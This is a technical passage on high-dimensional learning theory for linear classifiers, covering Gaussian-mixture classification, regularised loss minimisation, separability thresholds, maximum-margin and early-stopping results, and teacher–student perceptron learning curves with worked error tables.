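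The bracket in the formula for α shows what each clue contributes. The term ρ² comes from the position of the centre. The other term comes from the width, and it is proportional to R² when R is small, so it does nothing for the first examples: the curve starts as ρ√α for any σ. It matters most late in learning. As R approaches 1, the bracket approaches ρ² + (1/σ − σ)², and the best method needs fewer examples than averaging by a factor of 1 + (1/σ − σ)²/ρ². At ρ = 1 this factor is 3.25 for σ = 0.5. It is also 3.25 for σ = 2, so at this stage clouds twice as wide as the surrounding noise are as helpful for finding B as clouds half as wide. (They are much worse for classification, because the floor error is Φ(−ρ/σ).)

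For ρ = 1 and σ = 0.5 the two methods compare as follows.

| α | R, averaging | R, best method | Error, averaging | Error, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.447 | 0.473 | 31.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.790 | 18.6% | 13.9% |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.956 | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| ∞ (floor) | 1 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

To match the best method's error at α = 4, averaging needs α = 10.5.

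Because m(t) is a straight line, the optimal cost V is a parabola, with its turning point at γ = ρ/(R(1 − σ²)). For narrow clouds the parabola opens upwards, so the best method is a form of least squares that looks for a direction on which all the label-multiplied examples have nearly the same projection. For wide clouds the parabola opens downwards, and the method favours directions along which the projections are spread out. As σ approaches 1, the turning point moves to infinity and the relevant part of the parabola approaches the linear cost of the averaging rule.

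### The cost of estimating the covariance

The best method for narrow clouds requires knowing σ and relies on every other direction having width 1. Real measurements come in different units and are often correlated, so the clouds are ellipsoids with unknown axes. The classical method for this case is Fisher's linear discriminant. It estimates the covariance matrix that the two clouds share and multiplies the difference between the class averages by the inverse of that matrix. With a perfect estimate, this would be the same as rescaling the space until the clouds are round and then averaging.

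Wang and Jiang separate the cost of estimating the centres from the cost of estimating the covariance. For classes of equal size, let ρ now stand for half the distance between the centres after the rescaling that makes the clouds round. If only the centres are unknown, the error is that of the averaging rule. With known centres and an unknown covariance, the error is Φ(−ρ√(1 − 1/α)). When both are unknown, the two effects multiply:

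error = Φ(−ρR√(1 − 1/α)), with R² = αρ²/(1 + αρ²) and α > 1.

The extra factor comes from inverting a noisy matrix. Even if the clouds are perfectly round, with variance 1 in every direction, the sample covariance at α = 4 has variances ranging from about 0.25 to 2.25. Inverting it gives too much weight to the directions where the sample variance is small by chance. As α falls towards 1, the smallest variances approach zero and the error rises to 50%, whatever the separation. With fewer examples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse.

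For round clouds, the correction for shape only makes Fisher's rule less accurate. At ρ = 1 its error is 28.2% at α = 2, compared with 20.7% for averaging, and 17.4% at α = 16, compared with 16.6%. But the same correction lets Fisher's rule make use of the width of narrow clouds. At ρ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the rescaled separation is ρ/σ = 2, and Fisher's rule has a lower error than averaging once α exceeds about 1.45. Its error at α = 4 is 4.6%, close to the 4.4% of a method that is given σ in advance.

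A few examples per dimension are enough, even though a covariance matrix in 1,000 dimensions has 500,500 separate entries and α = 4 gives only 4,000 examples. *Asymptotic Generalization Bound of Fisher's Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2012) also concludes that the number of examples only has to grow in proportion to the dimension. The classifier uses a single direction computed from the matrix, and that direction can be roughly right even when many individual entries are wrong.

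For round clouds, *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) gives the cosine of the angle between the learned and the ideal boundary as a product of two factors, one for the unknown centres and one for the unknown covariance. The factor for the centres is the averaging rule's R. Very strong regularisation can bring the factor for the covariance back to 1, because it effectively removes the estimated covariance from Fisher's rule and turns it into averaging.

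### Many clouds, far apart

So far the clouds have overlapped considerably. Barkai and colleagues studied K well-separated clouds, whose centres lie a distance u apart, measured in cloud widths, with u much larger than 1. Their winner-take-all classifier has one weight vector for each class and chooses the class whose vector gives the largest projection. The number of examples needed for learning falls as the clouds move apart, and it falls much faster for the Hebb rule, where it scales as NKu⁻⁴, than for zero-temperature Gibbs learning, where it scales as NKu⁻². Zero-temperature Gibbs learning picks a machine at random from those with the fewest training errors. Despite its name, it is not the posterior sampling of the Bayesian calculation.

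The exponent 4 follows from the two-cloud formula. With u = 2ρ, the error is Φ(−ρR), so it drops substantially once the overlap R reaches about 1/ρ, which is very small when ρ is large. Early in learning R ≈ ρ√α, and setting this equal to 1/ρ gives α = ρ⁻⁴. The classifier does not find the direction itself until α is about ρ⁻², where R = 0.707.

When the clouds are well separated, the error can be small even if the overlap is small. At ρ = 5, for example, α = ρ⁻⁴ is 0.0016, or 16 examples in 10,000 dimensions. The estimate J is still 79° from B, but the error is already down to 16.3% because the projections of the two centres onto J are about two standard deviations apart. At α = ρ⁻² = 0.04, or 400 examples, the angle is 45° and the error is 0.02%.

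A rough count explains the exponent 2 of zero-temperature Gibbs learning. With far fewer examples than dimensions, many directions classify the whole training set correctly. Each example excludes about half of the remaining directions, so P examples leave a fraction of about 2⁻ᴾ. Directions with a small overlap R make up a fraction of about exp(−NR²/2) of the sphere. A direction chosen at random from those left typically has an overlap of 1/ρ only when the examples have excluded enough of the directions more nearly perpendicular to B. This requires P of order N/ρ², or α of order ρ⁻². The Hebb rule does better because it adds up the signal from every example, whereas Gibbs learning uses examples only to exclude directions.

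The factor K appears because each class receives only P/K of the examples. An exact formula by Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification*, makes this explicit for averaging. They consider K round clouds of equal size and width 1, whose centres lie in perpendicular directions at the same distance μ from the origin. The centres are then u = √2 μ apart, and the error is the probability that

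G₀ + max(G₁, …, G_{K−1}) ≥ h, with h = μ²/√(μ² + K/α).

The G's are independent standard normal variables. One represents noise in the score of the correct class, and the others represent noise in the competing scores. For K = 2 the formula reduces to the two-cloud curve. If K/α is much larger than μ², then h ≈ μ²√(α/K), and reaching a given h takes P = 4h²NKu⁻⁴ examples, which is the scaling law for the Hebb rule. The h needed for a given error also rises slowly with K, roughly as √(2 ln K), because the largest noise term tends to grow with the number of competing classes.

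The proof keeps K fixed while N grows. In simulations, Thrampoulidis and colleagues increased K until it equalled N, with K/α held constant. The formula still seemed to work, and it was more accurate at N = 200 than at N = 50. They also prove that averaging is Bayes-optimal for any fixed K when the classes have equal size and the centres are independent Gaussian vectors. In this setting, a least-squares classifier has a smaller h, multiplied by √(1 − 1/α) as in Fisher's rule. The advantage of averaging depends on how balanced the classes are. In a simulation with nine classes of unequal size in 300 dimensions, least squares made fewer errors than averaging once there were enough examples.

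## Fitting a linear classifier: loss, regularisation and separability

For two balanced round clouds, averaging the labelled examples is the best method. Practitioners rarely use it, and instead minimise a loss function, usually with a penalty on large weights, because this can also handle clouds that are elongated or unequal in size. On balanced round clouds these methods can at best equal averaging, so we need to find out how much worse each one does, and why.

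The learner chooses a weight vector w, which may have any length, to minimise

Σ ℓ(τ w·x) + (λN/2)|w|².

The loss ℓ(u) is a function of u = τ w·x, which is positive when w classifies the example correctly. The square loss is (1 − u)²/2, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − u) and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The second term is the ridge or ℓ2 penalty, with strength λ. The factor N keeps the penalty in proportion to the sum over P = αN examples.

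### The fixed-point equations

The equations of Mignacco and colleagues extend the calculation for a unit vector J to weights of any length. As before, t is the projection of an example left out of training, and γ is its projection after retraining. For round clouds t = m + √q ζ, where ζ is a standard normal variable. Now γ is the value of u that minimises ℓ(u) + (u − t)²/(2v), and the example's pull on the weights is f = (γ − t)/v. Six numbers then determine one another:

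m̂ = α⟨f⟩, q̂ = α⟨f²⟩, v̂ = −α⟨df/dt⟩,

m = ρ²m̂/(λ + v̂), q = (ρ²m̂² + q̂)/(λ + v̂)², v = 1/(λ + v̂).

- m is the average of τ w·x over new examples, and q is its variance, which equals |w|².
- v measures how far an example's projection moves for each unit of pull. It plays the part that c played for unit vectors.
- m̂ is the combined pull of the examples towards B, and q̂ is the noise that their pulls put into the weights.
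- v̂ is the curvature that the examples add to the cost, so λ + v̂ is the total stiffness with which the weights resist a pull.

The top line depends only on the loss and the bottom line only on the penalty. For the square loss, f = (1 − t)/(1 + v). For the hinge loss, f is (1 − t)/v, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. For the logistic loss, f has no closed form, but one can solve f = 1/(1 + exp(t + vf)) numerically.

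The iteration that gives a learning curve starts from guesses for m, q and v. Each step calculates the averages in the top line and then updates the bottom line. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* repeats this until the changes fall below 10⁻⁵, estimating the averages from 10,000 to 100,000 random draws where no formula exists. The iteration is unstable when λ is very small, so the paper starts from a larger λ and lowers it gradually. The test error is Φ(−m/√q), and the training error is the probability that γ is negative.

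In their Gaussian comparison proof, Mignacco and colleagues treat the pulls fⱼ as separate variables, so the noise in the data enters only through the sum Σ fⱼ(zⱼ·w). The comparison theorem replaces this sum with |w| Σ fⱼζⱼ + |f| g·w, where |f| is the length of the vector of pulls, the ζⱼ are P independent normal variables and g is a random vector with N components. The terms |w|ζⱼ are the noise in the projections, with variance |w|² = q, and g gives the noise in the weights.

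This route is hard to follow with more than two classes, because the weights then form a matrix and the usual loss combines the scores of all classes. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* instead constructs an approximate message passing algorithm whose only possible fixed point is the minimiser of the regularised loss, tracks the algorithm with one block of variables per cloud, and uses convexity to show that it converges. The resulting theorem covers K clouds, each with its own covariance, and a wide range of convex losses and penalties, but it assumes that the fixed-point equations have exactly one solution.

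### Why an infinitely strong penalty is best for balanced round clouds

The overlap is R = m/(ρ√q). Inserting the bottom line of the equations gives

R² = αρ²κ/(1 + αρ²κ), with κ = ⟨f⟩²/⟨f²⟩.

This is the curve of the averaging rule with α replaced by κα, where κ measures how evenly the examples influence the fit. It equals 1 if they all have equal influence and is smaller otherwise, so a fit with κ = 0.5 does no better than averaging half of the examples.

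As λ goes to infinity, the weights shrink towards zero and so do all the projections. Every example then contributes to the fit with the same strength, −ℓ′(0), and the fit becomes the averaging rule. The shrinking doesn't change the classification, which depends only on the direction of w. This argument holds for the square, hinge and logistic losses, and it explains why Mignacco and colleagues found that infinite λ reaches the Bayes-optimal error when the clouds are balanced.

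Mai and Liao (2019), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that the square loss is best when there is no penalty. This is surprising at first, since logistic regression is the maximum-likelihood method for the task, with the probability of the label +1 at a point x exactly 1/(1 + exp(−2ρB·x)). The core of the proof is geometric. At an unpenalised minimum the gradient is zero, so the label-multiplied examples, each weighted by its pull, must sum to zero, which restricts the list of P pulls to a subspace of dimension P − N. The most even list in this subspace is the projection of (1, 1, …, 1) onto it, and the residuals of least squares are exactly that projection.

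Mai and Liao also show that no weighted combination of unpenalised classifiers beats least squares, and that the square loss is still the best smooth convex loss when λ is set to its best value for each loss. These results assume that each label records which cloud the example came from. Least squares is no longer optimal when the examples instead come from a single cloud and a rule sets their labels.

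### The interpolation peak

For the square loss the equations can be solved by hand. The result is

R² = [αρ²/(1 + αρ²)] (1 − s²/α), with s = ½[1 + α + λ − √((1 + α + λ)² − 4α)].

The factor in square brackets is the averaging curve. The number s is the effective number of parameters divided by N. It falls to 0 as λ grows, and without a penalty it is the smaller of α and 1. The test errors at ρ = 1 are as follows, where "λ → 0" means the shortest of the best-fitting weight vectors.

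| α | λ → 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ → ∞ (averaging) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 34.9% | 34.4% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| 0.5 | 34.2% | 32.2% | 29.2% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 31.4% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 26.7% | 22.9% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 21.7% | 20.4% | 18.6% |

The unpenalised error falls to 33.9% at α = 0.41, rises to 50% at the interpolation peak, α = 1, and returns to 33.9% only at α = 1.41. At α = 1, discarding 59% of the examples would therefore reduce the error from 50% to 33.9%.

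The peak lies at α = 1, where the classifier can only just fit the training data. There are then as many equations w·x = ±1 as weights, and in general a single w solves them all. As with Fisher's rule, this w has very large weights along the directions in which the data happen to vary least, and those weights are almost entirely noise. Below α = 1 many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the shortest one avoids such large weights. Above α = 1 an exact fit is impossible and the noise starts to average out.

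A penalty keeps the weights from becoming enormous. Even λ = 0.1 lowers the error at α = 1 from 50% to 31.4%, and with this penalty the error falls at each step of the table.

### When a hyperplane can separate the training data

The square loss penalises any deviation of the projections from ±1, whereas the hinge and logistic losses are zero or close to zero for any projection far enough on the correct side. For these two losses, the critical point is the separability threshold, the value of α above which no hyperplane classifies all the training examples correctly.

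If labels are assigned by fair coin flips, the probability that a hyperplane through the origin can separate P points in N dimensions equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 fair coin tosses. Cover's 1965 argument shows this by adding the points one at a time and counting the labellings that such a hyperplane can produce. Each existing labelling extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if some separating hyperplane passes through that point. Counting the labellings that extend both ways is the same problem in N − 1 dimensions, which gives a recursion for the total. The probability of separability is exactly one half at P = 2N. In 1,000 dimensions, it is about 99% for 1,900 points and 1.5% for 2,100. As N grows with α = P/N fixed, the transition becomes a sharp threshold at α = 2.

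Clouds that lie apart are easier to separate. Take a unit vector J with overlap R. The projection t of an example, multiplied by its label, is normal with mean ρR and variance 1, and J has to be adjusted until every negative t has risen to zero. By the noise equation of the replica calculation, the squared pulls on J must add up to 1 − R². A separating direction with overlap R therefore exists as long as α times the average of t² over the negative values of t, counting positive values as zero, stays below 1 − R². Choosing the most favourable R gives

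α_sep = max over R of (1 − R²)/[(1 + a²)Φ(−a) − aφ(a)], with a = ρR.

Mignacco and colleagues derived the threshold for Gaussian clouds. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo, 2023) gives a formula that also allows unequal clouds and heavy tails. It reduces to the same threshold when the clouds are balanced and round.

| ρ | Floor error | Separability threshold |
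|---|---|---|
| 0 (random labels) | 50.0% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 3.70 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 7.70 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 20.7 |

With ρ = 1, N = 1,000 and 3,500 training examples, some hyperplane typically classifies every example correctly, although the ideal hyperplane misclassifies about 560 of them.

Unpenalised logistic regression has no finite solution below the threshold, where some weight vector w classifies every example correctly. Doubling w keeps every example correct and lowers the loss on each, so the total loss approaches zero only as w grows without bound. Above the threshold, every w misclassifies some examples, and lengthening it eventually raises the loss on those by more than it lowers the loss on the rest, so a finite minimum exists. Any positive λ, however small, gives a finite solution on both sides of the threshold.

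With K clouds, the single weight vector becomes a K × N matrix and the logistic loss becomes the cross-entropy loss, which compares the score of the correct class with all the others. For each cloud, m becomes a vector of K components and q becomes a K × K matrix. The threshold is still sharp, and *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* locates it numerically by letting λ go to zero. The threshold rises with K, since at fixed α each cloud contributes only P/K examples, and falls as the clouds get wider. In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and two to five clouds, the training error rose above zero at the threshold calculated from the equations. For balanced round clouds of equal width, the error again approaches the Bayes-optimal value as λ goes to infinity.

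### Maximum-margin classifiers

Logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution on separable data. Under gradient descent, the weight vector keeps growing, but its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, the hyperplane through the origin whose distance to the nearest training example is largest. Letting the penalty strength λ go to zero gives the same hyperplane.

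The two replica equations for a unit vector J cover this classifier. Let M be the margin, the smallest projection among the label-multiplied training examples. Examples with t below M have to rise to M and the others do not pull at all, so γ(t) is the larger of t and M, and the equations become

1 − R² = α⟨(M − t)₊²⟩, R = αρ⟨(M − t)₊⟩,

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero and t has mean ρR and variance 1. Solving them at ρ = 1 gives:

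| α | Margin M | Maximum-margin error | Unpenalised least squares | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 32.0% | 34.2% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 29.8% | 50.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 28.2% | 28.2% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 27.4% | 24.0% | 19.3% |
| 3.70 (threshold) | 0 | 27.0% | 22.4% | 18.7% |

The maximum-margin error has no peak here. It keeps falling, but by less than three percentage points between α = 1 and α = 3.70. The fall is slow because only the examples with t below M affect the classifier's direction, and they do so very unevenly. At the threshold, κ is only about 0.16, so in 1,000 dimensions the classifier needs 3,700 examples to reach the error that averaging would reach with about 600.

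The curve has a cusp at the threshold. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* and Adomaityte and colleagues both plot it for logistic regression with a very small λ, and a larger penalty smooths it out. "Double descent", the usual name for a test error that falls, rises and falls again, describes least squares well but can be misleading for logistic-type losses.

Montanari, Ruan and colleagues explain this difference in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019; journal version 2025). In regression, the squared test error of the shortest exact fit diverges at the interpolation point, so it must fall on either side. A classification error cannot exceed 100%, so it need not peak. They also proved exact formulas for the margin and the test error. Their inputs form a single Gaussian cloud and a noisy rule sets the labels, so their curves differ from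 those in the table. But in their simulations with 800 round dimensions, the error similarly falls as examples are added, up to the point where the data stop being separable.

### When a finite penalty is better

The case for an infinite penalty depends on the clouds being balanced, round and equally wide, and on having no prior knowledge of B.

When the clouds are elongated, with a shared covariance matrix C and centres at ±μ, the ideal weights point along C⁻¹μ. An infinite penalty reduces the fit to averaging, and the expected weights then point along μ. With no penalty, the expected weights point along C⁻¹μ, but the fitted weights are noisier. Mai and Liao describe the choice of λ as a trade-off between the bias in direction from a large penalty and the variance from a small one, and the best value is generally finite.

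Clouds that are narrow only along B also need a finite penalty. Averaging has no directional bias here because μ and C⁻¹μ point the same way, but a weaker penalty lets the fit use the small width along B as additional information about B. At ρ = 1, σ = 0.5 and α = 4, the square loss with λ ≈ 0.67 reaches the optimal overlap of 0.956.

**Unequal clouds.** When one cloud is larger, the classifier needs an offset b as well as weights w, and the penalty normally applies only to the weights. A very strong penalty therefore shrinks w to almost nothing but not b, and the classifier assigns every point to the larger cloud. When 80% of the points come from one cloud, with ρ = 1 and α = 4, ridge regression with an offset has a test error of 15.8% without a penalty, 14.6% at the best value, λ ≈ 1.2, and 20% with an infinite penalty. Mignacco and colleagues also found that the best λ is finite for unbalanced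 clouds.

The offset is the whole problem in this example. The same equations give

R² = ρ²k(α − s²)/(1 + αρ²k),

where k is four times the product of the two clouds' shares, here 0.64. The overlap is still largest when s = 0, which is the infinite penalty. Someone who sets the decision threshold separately, after fitting the direction, can therefore keep the strong penalty.

Even when two clouds are balanced, the best λ can be finite if their widths differ. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* reports this for ridge regression on two round clouds with variances of 0.1 and 0.01, where the best λ also changed with α.

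Sometimes the class centres differ in only a few features. The ridge penalty does not make use of this sparsity when the noise is the same in every direction, because it scales all the weights by the same factor. The ℓ1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. In the fixed-point equations, it moves every noisy weight towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the weight to zero if it would otherwise change sign. Most of the irrelevant weights become zero, which removes their noise from the classifier.

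*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* compares the two penalties for centres with one non-zero component in ten, using the square loss and the best λ for each. The noise has one variance in the relevant features and another in the irrelevant ones. When the relevant features were no noisier than the others, ℓ1 had a much lower test error once there were enough examples. When they were noisier, the two penalties performed about equally well. Training loss was a poor guide to the better method, because it was higher for ℓ1 where ℓ1 had a clearly lower test error. When examples were few and the relevant features had at most a tenth of the noise variance of the others, the best λ for ℓ1 was vanishingly small. The fit is then the weight vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights among all those that match the training labels exactly.

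### Perfect fits and early stopping

A training error of zero is a poor guide to the test error. Below α = 2, a maximum-margin classifier fits random labels perfectly and has a test error of 50%. At ρ = 1 and α = 3, it also fits the training data perfectly, but its test error is 27.4%.

The size of the margin is no better a guide to test error. In the table for ρ = 1, the margin shrinks from 1.29 to 0 while the test error improves. With random labels at α = 1, the margin is 0.47, four times as large as at ρ = 1 and α = 3, but the classifier has learned nothing. Montanari and colleagues likewise conclude that classical bounds based on the margin give no insight into the test errors of their models. In one of these models, a Gaussian stand-in for a two-layer network with random first-layer weights, the test error kept falling as the network grew well beyond the width needed to fit all the training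 data.

A perfect fit can also be harmless, which researchers call benign overfitting. When α is below 1, the square-loss formula for the shortest weight vector that fits all the ±1 targets gives an R² equal to 1 − α times its value for averaging. This factor is close to 1 when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. The examples are then nearly perpendicular to one another, so fitting one barely changes the fit to the others. At ρ = 5 and α = 0.1, the exact fit misclassifies 0.003% of new points and averaging misclassifies 0.001%. In this regime every example tends to lie exactly on the margin, and the maximum-margin classifier coincides with the shortest exact fit. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, proved bounds on the test error of maximum-margin classifiers even when some training labels are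 wrong. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a tight bound for clouds whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian ones.

Even when fitting every training example is harmless, stopping gradient descent earlier is often better. In the extreme case of balanced round clouds, if gradient descent on the logistic loss starts from w = 0, the best time to stop is after one step. That step gives all examples equal weight, so it produces exactly the averaging rule, and later steps cannot improve the direction.

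The best stopping time is later for elongated clouds. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies clouds whose variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next, with a fraction of the training labels flipped at random. In its simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 dimensions and a tenth of the labels flipped, the test error fell and then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

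In their theorem, the descent stops as soon as the weight vector is four times as long as the ideal vector C⁻¹μ. If the variance in the i-th direction falls as i⁻²ᵃ, with a above 1/2, the test error exceeds its floor by an amount of order P^(−2a/(2a+1)). No method has a better worst-case rate over the permitted cloud centres. By contrast, every linear classifier that fits the training data perfectly has an excess of at least order 1/ln P when N grows like P ln P. For a = 1, halving the excess with early stopping takes about 2.8 times as many examples. If the excess of a perfect fit followed the 1/ln P bound, halving it would mean squaring the number of examples, for instance from 1,000 to a million.

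The stopping rule uses the length of C⁻¹μ, which a learner does not know. The theorem therefore shows only that a good stopping time exists, and in practice one would look for it with held-out data. The theorem also gives rates without their constants, so unlike the fixed-point equations, it does not predict a learning curve.

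## Labels set by a rule: perceptron learning curves

The teacher–student task has no floor error, because a hidden hyperplane, rather than cloud membership, sets the labels. All inputs now come from one round cloud centred at the origin. The teacher T is the unit vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, and an input x has the label τ = sign(T·x). The learner produces a direction J as before, and its overlap with the teacher is R = J·T.

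Teacher and student disagree about the inputs that lie between their two hyperplanes. Seen in the plane that contains J and T, these inputs fill two opposite wedges, each with an opening angle equal to the angle θ between J and T. A round cloud has no preferred direction in this plane, so the wedges contain a fraction 2θ/2π of the inputs:

error = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

An overlap of 0.9 gives an error of 14.4%, and 0.99 still gives 4.5%. Close to R = 1, the error is about √(2(1 − R))/π. For cloud labels, the excess error above the floor was proportional to 1 − R. When a teacher sets the labels, reducing the error tenfold requires reducing 1 − R a hundredfold. This changes which training methods work well.

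### The large-α laws

The Hebb rule is again the easiest to calculate. An example multiplied by its label has a mean of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 along T, so the overlap follows the averaging curve for clouds with ρ = 0.80:

R² = 2α/(2α + π).

For large α, the error is then about 1/√(2πα), and *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, by Mace and Coolen, gives the same result. At α = 100 the error is still 4.0%. In the cloud task, the same overlap would give an error within 0.2 percentage points of the minimum.

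For the best possible method we can reuse Buhot and Gordon's equation 17. The label-multiplied examples have only positive components along T, so the density ratio w(λ) is 2 for positive λ and 0 for negative λ. The average of z among new examples with projection t is then

m(t) = φ(u)/Φ(u), with u = Rt/√(1 − R²),

and the best overlap satisfies α = R²/⟨m(t)²⟩. For balanced round clouds the best pull on J, which is proportional to m(t), was the same for every example. Here it is almost zero for examples that J already places well on the correct side, and large for those on the wrong side. Once J is roughly right, only examples near the boundary carry much information about it, and the Hebb rule drowns them in the others.

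Because the labels contain no noise, Gibbs learning picks a direction at random from those that classify every training example correctly. In the replica calculation, its overlap R_G is the square of the Bayes-optimal overlap, √R_G. For small errors, the Gibbs error is therefore √2 times the Bayes-optimal error.

| Method | Error at α = 1 | Error at α = 4 | Large-α law | α needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
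| Hebb rule | 28.6% | 17.8% | 0.399/√α | 1,590 |
| Least squares, best ridge penalty | 25.7% | 12.8% | 0.241/√α | 580 |
| Gibbs learning | 33.8% | 14.3% | 0.625/α | 62 |
| Maximum margin | 26.6% | 11.4% | 0.500/α | 50 |
| Bayes-optimal | 25.4% | 10.2% | 0.442/α | 44 |

The constants for least squares, maximum margin and the Bayes-optimal rule come from *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* by Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, who proved the formulas for convex losses with a ridge penalty. Their simulations in 1,000 dimensions agree closely with the curves, and the error bars are barely visible.

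At α = 1, least squares is almost as good as the Bayes-optimal rule, and Gibbs learning is the worst of the five. The order changes as α grows, because least squares penalizes any projection that differs from ±1, even when the example is far from the boundary. The residuals of these examples act as noise that persists however large α becomes. This noise also explains the best penalty, which Aubin and colleagues found to be λ ≈ 0.5708 at every α. This value is π/2 − 1, the ratio of the residual variance, 1 − 2/π, to the variance that a linear fit explains, 2/π.

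For the hinge and logistic losses, the best λ shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows, and with a fixed λ the error no longer falls as 1/α. Logistic regression with the best λ comes within about 10⁻⁵ of the Bayes-optimal error. On balanced round clouds, by contrast, an infinite λ was best for both losses. A λ tuned on one of these tasks could therefore be nearly the worst choice for the other.

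A count of the surviving directions shows where the 1/α comes from. Directions with error ε make up a fraction of roughly sin(πε)ᴺ of the sphere. Each of them classifies all P examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ. The average amount that survives is therefore proportional to

exp{N [ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε)]},

which is largest at ε ≈ 1/α. There are many more directions far from the teacher than near it, but the far ones fail more often. The estimate gets the constant wrong, 1 instead of 0.625, because it averages the surviving volume over training sets, and rare training sets inflate that average.

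### Why the worst-case bound is looser

Computational learning theory treats the same task without assuming a round cloud. Its basic measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of hyperplanes through the origin is N. For any distribution of inputs, the general theorem bounds the gap between training error and true error by a constant times √(N/P) for all weight vectors at once. If the training error is zero, the true error is therefore at most of order 1/√α.

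Aubin and colleagues compare this rate with the 1/α rate of the maximum-margin and Bayes-optimal rules. They also plot a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels on the actual inputs. This bound also falls only as 1/√α.

On P examples, the training error of a fixed classifier with true error ε fluctuates by about √(ε(1 − ε)/P), which is largest for classifiers near 50% error. The theorem has to cover those classifiers too, because it applies to all weight vectors. As Aubin and colleagues note, an earlier replica calculation found weight vectors in this task whose gap between training and true error shrinks only as 1/√α. So no uniform bound can shrink faster than that, but a learner that fits all its examples never chooses those vectors when α is large.

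For learners with zero training error, there is a sharper VC bound. It considers P training points together with P further points and counts the ways in which hyperplanes can label all 2P. In the limit of large N a standard version is

error ≤ 2 log₂(2eα)/α.

This bound has nearly the right shape, but it is loose. It stays above 100% until α is about 12, and at α = 100 it allows an error of 18%, while the maximum-margin classifier has an error of 0.5%. The bound is 36 times larger because it has to hold for every input distribution and every direction that fits the data.

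Bounds based on the margin do even worse. Aubin and colleagues evaluate one that is proportional to the length of the maximum-margin weight vector divided by √α. That length grows in proportion to α, because the margin shrinks as more examples fall close to the boundary, so the bound increases with the number of examples.

### The jump when weights can only be ±1

Suppose every component of the teacher is +1 or −1, up to a common scale, and the learner knows this. There are then 2ᴺ candidate rules. A candidate that differs from the teacher in a fraction (1 − R)/2 of its weights has overlap R, and the number of such candidates is about exp(N s(R)), where

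s(R) = −[(1 + R)/2] ln[(1 + R)/2] − [(1 − R)/2] ln[(1 − R)/2].

As before, each survives all the examples with probability (1 − ε)ᴾ, so the average number of survivors with overlap R is about

exp{N [s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]}.

Whether candidates other than the teacher fit the whole training set depends on how many there are and how often they err. Near the teacher, there are far too few to make up for their errors. Flipping one weight among 1,000 changes the classification of 2% of inputs, so at α = 1.245 the candidate makes about 25 mistakes on the training set on average. There are only 1,000 such neighbours, and each has a chance of roughly e⁻²⁵ of making no mistakes. With ±1 weights, the other candidates that fit the training set therefore all lie at some distance from the teacher, whereas a learner with continuous weights can approach it in ever smaller steps.

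As α grows, those remaining candidates far from the teacher are eliminated. Once α exceeds 1.448, the bracket in the formula is negative for every R below 1, so the teacher is almost certainly the only candidate left. The bracket last reaches zero at an overlap of about 0.70, well below 1.

The actual jump comes earlier, again because rare training sets dominate the average number of survivors. At N = 1,000, α = 1.3 and R = 0.7, that average is about e⁴³, yet a typical training set leaves none. Averaging the logarithm of the number instead, with the replica method, gives a transition at α = 1.245. Just below it, a randomly chosen survivor has an overlap of about 0.69 with the teacher and an error of 26%, which drops to zero just above it. This is the jump to perfect generalisation that Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung described in 1990. Above the transition, only the teacher fits the examples,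 but this does not show that any fast algorithm can find it among the 2ᴺ candidates.

### A rule acting on two clouds

A linear rule can also label inputs that form two clouds. Marangi and colleagues found that the student generalised better the further apart the clouds lay, and they recovered the single-cloud curve as the clouds merged. For large training sets, the asymptotic behaviour of the error is the same with and without clusters. When examples are few, adding more can raise the error for some parameter values.

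Both effects are easy to see in Equation 17 when the cluster axis B coincides with T. With centres at ±ρB and ρ = 1, the mean of the label-multiplied examples along T is 1.17, compared with 0.80 for a single cloud, so the overlap starts to rise about 46% faster.

Late in learning, the Bayes-optimal error remains 0.442/α when the clusters are separated, because two effects of the separation cancel. Separation multiplies the density of inputs near the teacher's hyperplane by e^(−ρ²/2), so a given small angle θ between learner and teacher causes fewer errors by exactly this factor. But the informative examples also lie near the hyperplane, so the learner receives fewer of them and its angle is larger by a factor of e^(ρ²/2).

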